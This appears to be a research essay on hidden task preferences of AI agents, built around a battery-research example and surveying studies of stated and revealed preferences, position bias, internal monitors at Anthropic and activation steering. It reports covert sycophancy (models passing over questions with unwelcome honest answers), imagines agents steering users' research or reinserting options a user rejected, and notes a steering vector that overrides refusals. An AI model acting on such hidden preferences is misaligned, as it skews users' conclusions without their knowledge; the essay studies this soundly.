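# Hidden preferences of AI agents in human workflows

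## The claim and the background it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out several steps of a task and chooses among actions with little human help. People now use agents for parts of their own thinking, such as finding what others have written on a question, picking out what deserves attention, and suggesting what to try next. At many of these steps, more than one option would be acceptable, and an agent may consistently favour one kind. That tendency is a preference, in a sense that implies nothing about feeling or consciousness. A preference is hidden from the person who uses the result if they cannot see it or cannot see what it changed, but it may still affect what they conclude.

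Nicholas Kees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, stated this concern early and compactly. Their essay appeared in February 2023, and the relevant passage, in a part headed "Cyborg cognition", is three sentences long. It contains four separate statements:

1. When people bring automated agents into a workflow, they create opportunities for a new set of preferences, those of an AI, to affect how the thinking goes.
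2. While those preferences are aligned with people's own, this is "not an immediate problem".
3. The preferences are nearly always opaque to the people concerned.
4. So they direct the process in ways that people do not properly understand.

The "so" makes explicit a link that Kees and janus leave to the reader. It also hides a gap between statement 1, which is about opportunities, and statement 4, which is about steering that is already happening. An opportunity becomes steering only if the agent has a preference strong enough to change a choice and that choice changes the outcome. The reassurance in statement 2 is also fragile because it depends on a condition that a person who cannot see the preferences has trouble checking.

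### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a training procedure sets. Given the text so far, it returns a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of these single predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

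A program produces text by drawing one token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the end and running the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a vast body of human writing.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues documents, and a document that opens with a question can continue with a good answer, a bad answer or more questions. Kees and janus regard a base model as a simulator, something that continues any text or character without goals of its own. On their account, it never makes its predictions less accurate to steer the text towards some outcome.

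Companies then train base models to act as assistants. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Kees and janus argue that this narrows what a user can get from a model and gradually makes the model more goal-directed, so that everything the user receives has passed through its "preferences and biases".

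Most current agents are assistant models inside a loop. A program gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. The model outputs an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model produces the next action. Kees and janus define an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that can be modeled well as having goals or preferences and that deliberately selects actions to achieve them. Their definition rules out agents without preferences, but under the looser one, whether a given agent has preferences is a question to investigate.

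A workflow is the sequence of steps, human and automated, by which a piece of work gets done. A choice point is a step with more than one acceptable option, meaning that the work would pass inspection whichever option the agent took. Someone checking the work can flag a citation to a nonexistent paper as an error, but not a choice between acceptable options.

### Thought as a path

Kees and janus picture thinking as a journey through a landscape. A mind makes many small moves on the way to a result, and each move follows the rules of the mental machinery behind it. Preferences cause some of these moves directly and have no part in others. In this picture, a system is an agent because its preferences coordinate the journey by changing the path at "critical points". A single nudge has little effect, but many nudges in the same direction add up.

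They give no rule for identifying critical points. A choice point need not be critical, since an agent may choose between two sources that would have led to the same conclusion.

Base models lack these coordinating preferences, and Kees and janus compare prompting one to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys physics at every instant, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to guess where it will stop. They write that agents are easier to predict, since an observer can often reason from an agent's preferences and ignore its inner workings. This is in slight tension with statement 3, because preferences can help people predict agents only if people can sometimes learn what those preferences are. Perhaps both claims hold, because even if nobody can read a preference from the inside of a neural network, somebody may still be able to infer it, but only by observing enough of the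 agent's choices.

Kees and janus describe neural networks in general as black boxes, including base models, so opacity alone does not set agents apart in their argument. They worry that with agents, an opaque system also does the steering.

Kees and janus raised it in a larger argument about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of that research to language models while people supplied the oversight. Kees and janus objected that work on better automated researchers is also work on more powerful autonomous agents, and they expected such agents, by default, to take control of the long-term future away from humanity. Instead of handing alignment research to agents, they wanted to speed it up by pairing people with base models so that only the human steers (the "cyborg" of the title). The four statements do not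 depend on alignment research or on that forecast.

### A researcher and her agent

A materials scientist wants a battery that charges quickly in the cold. She asks an agent to search the literature, shortlist 15 papers, summarise them, propose a next experiment and draft a plan for it. In this invented example, the search finds 300 papers, of which 60 are good enough for the shortlist. Those 60 papers allow about 53 trillion different shortlists. If the agent favours computer simulations over laboratory measurements, it can fill the shortlist with good simulation papers without breaking any instruction.

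In her case, the agent's preference for simulation can affect which papers she thinks about. This does her no immediate harm if she would have favoured simulation herself on reflection. But she sees only 15 good titles, not the 45 others that also deserved a place, and she cannot tell from those 15 that the agent has a preference. When the draft plan then proposes a simulation, she may think the field is moving in that direction.

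### How much work agents do in 2026

In early 2023 she would have had trouble finding such an agent. Kees and janus described models that lost track of long documents and whose mistakes led to more mistakes. The most detailed figures on what has changed since come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic sells the agents they describe.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, a figure from Anthropic's amended filing for a stock-market listing, and that engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing.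 Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or make clear how much of the code goes into use without human changes, and that Anthropic acknowledges there that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

The share of code an agent writes is a weak guide to who makes the choices, since an engineer can specify every function and have the agent only write it out. A closer measure is the index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction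 and oversees the work, and the AI can do most of the task itself. The battery scientist's agent would be at about this level. By this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026). AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

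Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. An automatic monitor that checks actions before they take effect blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. A shortlist of sound papers that favours simulation would presumably trigger neither system.

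Some of the decisions people delegate to agents can shape a line of research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

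Anthropic also describes day-to-day research as largely a series of decisions about what to do next, and it tested its models on such decisions. Its staff took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed each model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026. Because the human had gone astray at each of these moments, Anthropic does not present this as a fair contest between people and models. Using Claude as the judge raises a further doubt, because if the judge and the tested model shared a preference for one kind of next step, the judge would score that preference as good judgement.

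METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported in November 2026 that METR found human researchers still in control and much of the speed-up coming from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also found some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

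Anthropic is an unusual workplace, but people elsewhere also delegate work to agents. Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The figure appears in its study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. Heavy use does not mean that agents can replace the people who use them. Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, according to a 17 November 2026 entry in its *Our latest work*.

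### Which statements are empirical

These figures show that agents now face a great many choices. They do not settle any of the four statements, which need different kinds of support.

Statement 2, that aligned preferences pose no immediate problem, is conceptual. If "aligned" preferences are those that lead to choices the user would endorse once they understood them, the statement follows more or less from the definition. Experiments can test whether a particular agent's preferences are aligned, but they cannot refute the statement.

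The claim that agents bring in a new set of preferences (statement 1) is also conceptual as Kees and janus stated it, because their definition of an agent already includes preferences that select actions. For a model in a loop with tools, the claim is empirical. Supporting it requires evidence that the system has consistent preferences across many choices and that these preferences affect its actions.

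Statement 3, on opacity, is empirical once we specify who is looking and at what. A developer who can inspect the network may well get a different answer from a scientist who has a list of 15 titles. Kees and janus give no count to support "nearly always". Statement 4 is also empirical, and it needs the most evidence because it adds a causal claim to the claim about understanding. Testing it would require comparing the plan the battery scientist received with the plan she would have received from an otherwise identical agent that leaned the other way, and then finding out whether she could have traced the difference to the agent.

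## What counts as a preference in an AI system

Saying that the battery scientist's agent prefers simulation papers can mean at least four things, and research on AI preferences uses the word "prefer" for all of them.

If a user asks an agent which kind of paper it would rather read and it answers "simulations", it has given a stated preference, though the answer has no consequences.

The agent may pick simulation papers and then work with them. That is a revealed preference, a term from economics for what people's purchases, rather than their survey answers, imply about their tastes.

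A researcher may record hundreds of an agent's choices between papers and compute a score for each paper, so that the agent usually picks the one with the higher score. This score, called a fitted utility, summarises the agent's choices, but the agent need not contain any number that corresponds to it.

Finally, the agent may do many different things that all serve to get simulations done. Kees and janus describe this kind of preference in *Cyborgism*, where they compare preferences to a conductor who unites thought "behind a common purpose". They expect agents to resist being led in directions they don't prefer. An agent with this coordinating preference would search for simulations, shortlist them and plan them. If the scientist removed them from the shortlist, it would find another way to bring them back. An agent with only a revealed preference for simulation papers would continue with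 the list she gave it.

### What can pass for a preference

Several things other than a preference can produce a shortlist full of simulations.

An agent may leave out laboratory papers because it cannot summarise them, for example if it extracts figures well from tables but poorly from microscope images. To rule this out, a tester has to offer options that the agent handles equally well. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, although its answers carry some information. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100, along with five components of it. Interest, challenge and value formed a "want" factor, and mastery and fear formed an "able" factor. The two factors overlapped considerably, with a correlation of 0.66, but each helped to predict overall motivation. In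 separate sessions, the models had to choose between two tasks and carry one out. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. The models are old by now, and their ratings of their own ability do not measure skill. A lack of skill can also hide a coordinating preference, because an agent that loses track of its plan cannot pursue anything for long.

The agent may be following an instruction. Companies usually put standing text before the user's request, often hidden from the user, and that text may include an instruction to favour work the agent can reproduce on a computer. The shortlist then reflects the company's preference. A tester can remove or reverse the instruction and see whether the tendency persists. Instructions are hard to separate from the rest of the text, since almost anything in it can work like one. Nahum and colleagues found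 that models strongly avoided a task when a sentence before it described the effort as futile, and chose a task more often when the sentence promised $1,000 or threatened a punishment.

An agent may favour whatever comes first in the search results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested for this by showing models each pair of options twice, with the positions swapped the second time. A model that chooses by content should pick the same option both times. The models did this in all 1,260 comparisons where one option was clearly better. Position decided the choice in 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off and 42% of those where the options had equal value. This bias matters at choice points because the acceptable options are often close in value. It can also distort stated preferences, since survey questions have an order too.

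A habit from training data is harder to distinguish from a preference. A model trained on a lot of text about simulations may simply write about them more readily. But all of a model's dispositions come from training, so origin can't separate preferences from habits. A tendency meets the definition of a preference if it persists when someone rewords the request or lays the alternatives side by side; otherwise it is a habit tied to certain wording. Similarly, a model's statement that it loves learning new things may only repeat a common phrase, so it is weak evidence of a preference until the model's choices agree with it.

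### From pairs of choices to a score

Researchers usually measure preferences by showing a model two options at a time and recording which one it picks. Its answers are partly random, so the result for each pair is the percentage of tries in which it picks each option.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these percentages into one score, β, for each option. It assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

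P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, which converts them to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. With R for the score in Elo points, the formula becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

For a gap of 600 points, the exponent is −600/400 = −1.5, and 10^(−1.5) is about 0.032, so the probability is 1/1.032, or about 97%. A gap of 100 points gives only 64%, a preference that a person watching a few choices could easily miss. Wang and colleagues account for position bias by adding a number, α, to the difference in favour of whichever option comes first.

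The formula produces scores for any set of choices, even choices that no scores describe well. If an agent always picks paper A over B, B over C, and C over A, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, although the agent's choices never varied. One score per option works only if choices are transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Researchers therefore count cycles like the one above to measure how coherent a set of preferences is.

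### Utilities fitted to what models say

*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found little coherence in leading models' pairwise preferences, which were often cyclic and changed when a tester added or removed an irrelevant option.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a very different conclusion a few months later. They asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing each pair from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders. The answers had no consequences, so these were stated preferences.

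To fit utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. It gives each option an average utility μ and also a variance σ², as if the option's appeal varied from one comparison to the next along a bell curve:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Choices are less predictable when an option has a large variance, whereas Bradley–Terry assumes equal noise for every option.

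Larger models gave more coherent answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their answers better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across languages, wordings and labels for the options, and even when the question came in the middle of long software-engineering logs. An agent's preferences would need this stability to matter, since an agent makes choices in the middle of other work.

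One experiment comes close to testing for a coordinating preference. It used 20 scenarios in which an early state makes a good or bad final state more likely. Larger models tended to value the early states as means to the final ones, and this pattern broke down when the probabilities were unrealistic. But the models only rated descriptions and did not have to pursue a final state through several steps.

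The result that drew the most objections was Mazeika and colleagues' calculation, based on GPT-4o's answers, that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison for the same countries with rating scales. GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but ranked the countries when it had none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models express indifference by answering "equal" or "depends" to questions about stated preferences, and those answers made up between 48% and 100% of the total across models.

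This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o holds a firm ranking of nationalities, but it is less reassuring for workflows. The battery scientist's agent must fill 15 places and cannot answer "neutral" for any of them, so a slight tendency that disappears on a questionnaire could still determine which papers she reads.

### Models that had to do what they chose

Wang and colleagues tested revealed preferences in 20 models from ten providers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model saw two tasks in random order, named its choice on the first line of its response, and then started that task. This is a better test than asking hypothetical questions, because the choice determined what the model did next.

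Wang and colleagues' first experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with exactly twice as many items in the longer one. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, writing Roman numerals), and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke meanings for acronyms). Each model made 900 choices. At the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, a pattern Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion. A general dislike of long answers would not explain this difference, because it would have led models to choose the shorter version equally often for both kinds of task.

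The gap grew with capability, as measured by a general index of model intelligence. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that do not, though the latter could be chance (p = 0.10). More capable reasoning models were also more willing to take on long creative tasks.

The name "tedium aversion" goes a little beyond the evidence, though. Temperature conversions have right answers, so a longer list offers more chances to get one wrong, whereas a metaphor can hardly be incorrect. Models that tended to avoid errors would make similar choices, but that would be a preference for avoiding mistakes rather than for avoiding tedium.

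In the second experiment, models chose between questions and then answered the one they had picked. Wang and colleagues used 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, they let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent a question that would prompt each piece. For example, an essay on fungi became the basis for a casual question about why scientists are only now discovering so much about them.

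Nearly every model preferred leisure questions to every other category, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements scored well below zero in all 20 models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 points, which by the calculation above means it would choose the favourite at least 97% of the time. The models largely agreed on how to rank the categories, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

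Wang and colleagues regard the models' liking for leisure as emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain it. Of their findings, it is also the one that habit could best explain. When models wrote freely, 336 of 400 essays were "contemplative", which is evidently their default style. Leisure questions are defined as those whose answers resemble the text models produce by default, so choosing one may be little more than continuing in that style. Wang and colleagues could not test how much of the tendency existed before assistant training because they had no access to base models.

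For a larger set of 514 questions, models labelled 15 features of each, and the researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Models avoided obscene questions most strongly (−463 Elo points). They favoured questions where an answer could help a lot (204) and avoided those where it could do harm (−120). They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome (−310). By the Elo formula, such a question would win about one comparison in seven against a question that was otherwise the same.

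Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, in which a model passes over the question instead of openly flattering the user. If the tendency carries over to research, it should worry the battery scientist, because the most useful paper in her search may be the one that shows her idea won't work. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate for each model relies on that model's own labels, and models disagreed moderately about which questions had which features.

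The third experiment used realistic tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Models tended to choose professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. They showed little preference for or against manufacturing and health care. To save money, the researchers stopped each response after 300 tokens without telling the models. Agreement between models was weaker here, with a median correlation of 0.53 across industry sectors, and some pairs hardly agreed.

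These results are good evidence that models have revealed preferences about tasks, but weaker evidence about an agent at work. The prompts for questions and occupational tasks explicitly asked which option the model would prefer, though the tedium prompt only told it to pick one. The battery scientist never asks her agent which papers it would like to read, and these results don't show whether a preference that appears in a forced choice also changes ordinary work.

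### How coherent the choices are

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences for both the questions and the occupational tasks.

Position bias complicates this finding. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first occupational task it saw by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1. By the Elo formula, it would choose the first task about 89% of the time even if it liked that task 600 points less than the second. Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second task by 639 points. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on occupational tasks, averaging about 100 points, compared with 417 for models that do not. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of only 16 points.

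Wang and colleagues removed position bias from the preference scores but not from the count of cycles. When they left out the models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation for questions weakened only a little, to −0.60. For occupational tasks it weakened to −0.25, which can't be distinguished from zero with the 13 models that remained. So the rise in coherence looks fairly well supported for questions but doubtful for occupational tasks.

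The two groups also disagree about what position bias means. Mazeika and colleagues treat "always pick A" as a way for a model to express indifference when it has no neutral answer. Their evidence is that utilities predict choices better after averaging over both orders, which makes such pairs 50–50. Wang and colleagues count intransitive choices as incoherent whether or not position caused them. Buchanan and Foster's finding that position matters most between equal options supports the indifference reading, at least for small biases, but that reading doesn't fit a bias that can override a 600-point gap.

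Either interpretation is a problem for the scientist. Averaging over both orders is a sound way to isolate preferences in an experiment, but her agent sees the search results in only one order. If it is indifferent and takes the top 15, the search engine's ranking determines what she reads.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested coherence in decisions with uncertain outcomes. They gave four models medical cases and asked, in separate prompts, for the probability that the patient had a certain condition and for a decision: diagnose it, rule it out, or defer. From the decisions they inferred how costly each model seemed to consider a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

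- diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: cost of deferral

A coherent model diagnoses illness, rules it out, or defers, depending on which has the lowest expected loss. Suppose the probability of illness is 0.2, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a missed illness has a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 0.8 for diagnosing illness and 1 for ruling it out, so the model should diagnose illness unless deferring has an expected loss below 0.8.

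Between 61% and 82% of the models' decisions matched the inferred costs. Yamin and colleagues call this a "substantial but imperfect" degree of consistency, while Wang and colleagues, citing the same work, call it only moderate. Some evidence favors the more cautious description. Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored the same decisions they used to infer the costs, which would inflate the match. Some models also deferred in almost every case under some conditions, which makes their decisions easy to fit. When the prompt included an explicit probability, consistency rose to between 85% and 100%, but the inferred costs also changed, so the preferences are not very stable.

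The costs that the models reported for themselves matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Stated preferences were therefore a poor guide to revealed ones, even allowing for the advantage that the inferred costs had. Instructions only partly replaced the models' tendencies. When a prompt specified which costs to use, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5 at its highest reasoning level, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings.

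### Preferences that depend on a role

Preferences also change with the persona a model adopts. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians by opening the prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden". Changing only the name could give the same model an almost unrelated set of preferences. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump.

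More training can have a similar effect. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use AI. In one set, the users mostly wanted to exploit others. The researchers then used Wang and colleagues' method to offer the models tasks that would benefit either the user or somebody else. The preference for helping the user over a third party had a strength of 1.57 in the original model and 0.15, close to none, in the copy trained on exploitative users. The pattern was less clear in a second model.

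The preferences may still be real. A company normally deploys an assistant in one persona, with the same standing instructions for every user, and its preferences may be quite stable within that setting. But they then belong to the agent as deployed, including its persona and instructions, so a test of the same network in another role may give the wrong answer about the agent that the battery scientist uses.

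### Three hard cases

A thermostat set to 19 °C follows its owner's instruction and adds no new preference, although its behaviour alone could pass for a very simple case of a coordinating preference. It makes no statements, but it regularly turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above it, a utility that peaks at 19 °C fits this behaviour perfectly, and it pushes the room back towards that temperature whenever someone opens a window. However, the owner picked the temperature, and turning the dial changes the behaviour at once. If the sensor reads two degrees too low, the room ends up at 21 °C, but the cause is poor measurement, which is comparable to a lack of skill.

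A coding agent writes everything in Python unless the user names another language. It may be better at Python, or the company's standing instructions may require it. If it switches to a faster language as soon as a task calls for speed, Python is only a default. If it still picks Python when another language would suit the task as well and it writes both equally well, it has a revealed preference. This counts as a preference even though the amount of Python in its training data explains it. If the agent also reorganises a project so that Python becomes the obvious choice, or brings Python back after the user has rejected it, it is starting to coordinate several steps around that preference.

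The third case is a base model that continues a story about a smuggler who wants to reach the coast. For 20 pages she refuses money, lies to friends and changes her route, all to get there. Her preference coordinates her actions as well as any agent's does. But if the opening said she wanted to stay at home, the same model would write that story just as readily. The preference belongs to the character, which fits the view in *Cyborgism* that a base model has no goal of its own for the text. The case becomes harder if a program connects the smuggler's words to real tools. Her choices then have effects outside the story, and as long as she stays in character, the whole system behaves like an agent that wants to reach the coast.

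### The sense that the concern needs

Kees and janus's concern applies only if an agent has a revealed preference that depends on the content of the options and persists across many choice points in the role people use it for. The agent does not need to state the preference, and Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that its statements might be wrong. Fitted utilities are useful mainly because they measure how strong a tendency is.

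The agent also doesn't need coherent preferences about everything. The battery scientist's agent could have cyclic preferences about paintings and pets and still choose simulation papers every time. The dispute over coherence matters more for the claim that models have value systems than for the concern about workflows.

Kees and janus had coordinating preferences in mind, and the word "steering" suggests a goal. But a plain tendency towards simulation would push the search, the shortlist and the plan in the same direction even if the agent had no further aim. Coordination would make the problem harder to correct. If the agent had only a plain tendency and the scientist noticed it, she could ask for ten laboratory papers and would probably get a balanced plan. An agent with a coordinating preference might include the papers and then find reasons in the plan to set them aside. Wang and colleagues'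 forced choices do not distinguish between these two kinds of agent, because each trial ends with the task the model picked.

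## When a preference changes what an agent does

An agent can have a strong preference that makes no difference to anyone's work. If the battery scientist's search had found only 15 papers good enough for the shortlist, her agent would have listed those 15 whether or not it favoured simulations. To know whether a preference matters, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the preference had been different.

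### Influence as a difference

The comparison holds the task fixed, changes only the preference, and looks at the outcome. Because an agent's choices are partly random, it uses averages over many runs:

influence = E[Y | do(P = p), task] − E[Y | do(P = p′), task]

Y is the outcome expressed as a number, and E is its average. P is the preference, p is the one the agent has, and p′ is the one we compare it with. The term do(P = p), from the mathematics of causation, means that someone sets the preference to p rather than finding an agent that already has it.

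For the shortlist, let Y be the number of simulation papers among the 15, and suppose that half of the 60 good papers are simulations. A neutral agent that fills the places at random has an average Y of 7.5. An agent with a preference of 100 Elo points for simulation picks the simulation in 64% of choices between one paper of each kind. If it fills the places one at a time, its average Y is about 9.3. An equally strong preference for laboratory work would lower the average to about 5.7. The influence of the preference for simulation is therefore about 1.8 papers compared with a neutral agent, and about 3.6 compared with an agent that has the opposite preference. With a preference of 600 points for simulation, the agent would list about 14 simulations.

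The result also depends on which outcome we measure. Let Y instead be 1 if the final plan proposes a simulation and 0 otherwise. If the planning step would propose a simulation after reading any shortlist with at least two simulation papers, the preference changes the shortlist but has almost no influence on the plan.

### Causing a choice and predicting it

The scientist can't run this comparison herself, since she has no way to adjust her agent's preferences. She could more easily collect shortlists from many agents and ask each agent which kind of paper it likes. If the agents that say they like simulations also list more of them, the stated preference predicts the shortlist but may not cause it. Some agents may come from a company that trained them mostly on computational work and also connected them to a database of computational papers. Those agents would say they like simulations because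 of their training, but list more of them because of the database. If someone removed the preference and kept the database, the shortlists would stay the same.

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) uses a comparison of this kind to define an agent. Under its causal definition, an agent is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world.

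Suppose the scientist tells her agent that a colleague will replace every simulation paper on the list with a laboratory paper. If the agent has a coordinating preference for simulation, it now has a reason to change what it does, whereas with only a plain tendency it would hand in the same list as before. By this test, it is an agent with respect to simulations only if it has the coordinating preference.

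The formula for influence varies the preference while holding the effects of actions fixed. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A plain tendency can therefore have a large influence on the scientist's reading without making the system an agent by their definition.

### Changing a preference inside the model

Activation steering comes closest to letting researchers turn a preference up or down. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can add other numbers to these and see how the model's behaviour changes.

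Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, first looked for a pattern in the activations that goes with preference. They used two models whose internals anyone can inspect, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. From each model's choices between pairs of tasks they fitted a utility for every task. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the utility of a task from the activations x that the model produces on reading it:

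estimated utility = w · x + b

The list of weights w is a direction in the space of activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. On tasks outside its training data, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left an entire topic out of the training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

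A probe like this might only detect what a task is about. If a model likes mathematics, a detector for mathematics will predict its choices quite well. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they added a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with the model's choices at about 0.95. By default, Gemma's scores were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. The order reversed when a prompt made Gemma play an evil character. The scores from a comparison probe, trained on the output of a separate model that only encodes the content of text, did not reverse.

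To test for causation and not just prediction, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks. They added the preference vector to its activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. The change was small, at most 6% of the typical size of the activations at that layer. At one end of the range of steering strengths, Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time, and at the other end about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. In the formula, with Y as 1 when the model picks the steered task, the difference is about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

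That figure comes from steering both tasks at once, in opposite directions. When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, they could make the model reject it every time, but steering it upwards gave only a small boost. They suspect that most ordinary tasks already score too high to rise much further. They also chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, partly to keep the model's text coherent. The probe predicted Qwen's choices very well, and better than it predicted Gemma's. But Qwen showed no comparable swing under the methods they tried, so the vector has no demonstrated causal role in that model.

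*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, describes a much smaller effect. Steering moved Gemma's choices by about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model had no firm favourite, and the report calls the causal evidence weak. The steering direction came from a probe at layer 31. In the later work, the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and was strongest at layer 23, where the researchers took their main measurements. The choice of layer could well explain much of the difference, though the two experiments also used different sets of tasks.

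It is harder to tell whether steering changes only the preference. Gilg and colleagues found that the same vector separates true statements from false ones, and that steering along it can override the model's refusals of harmful requests. The vector may therefore represent something broader, such as a general sense of good and bad, in which case steering changes several things at once. The experiment also doesn't show how much the vector contributes when the model runs without steering.

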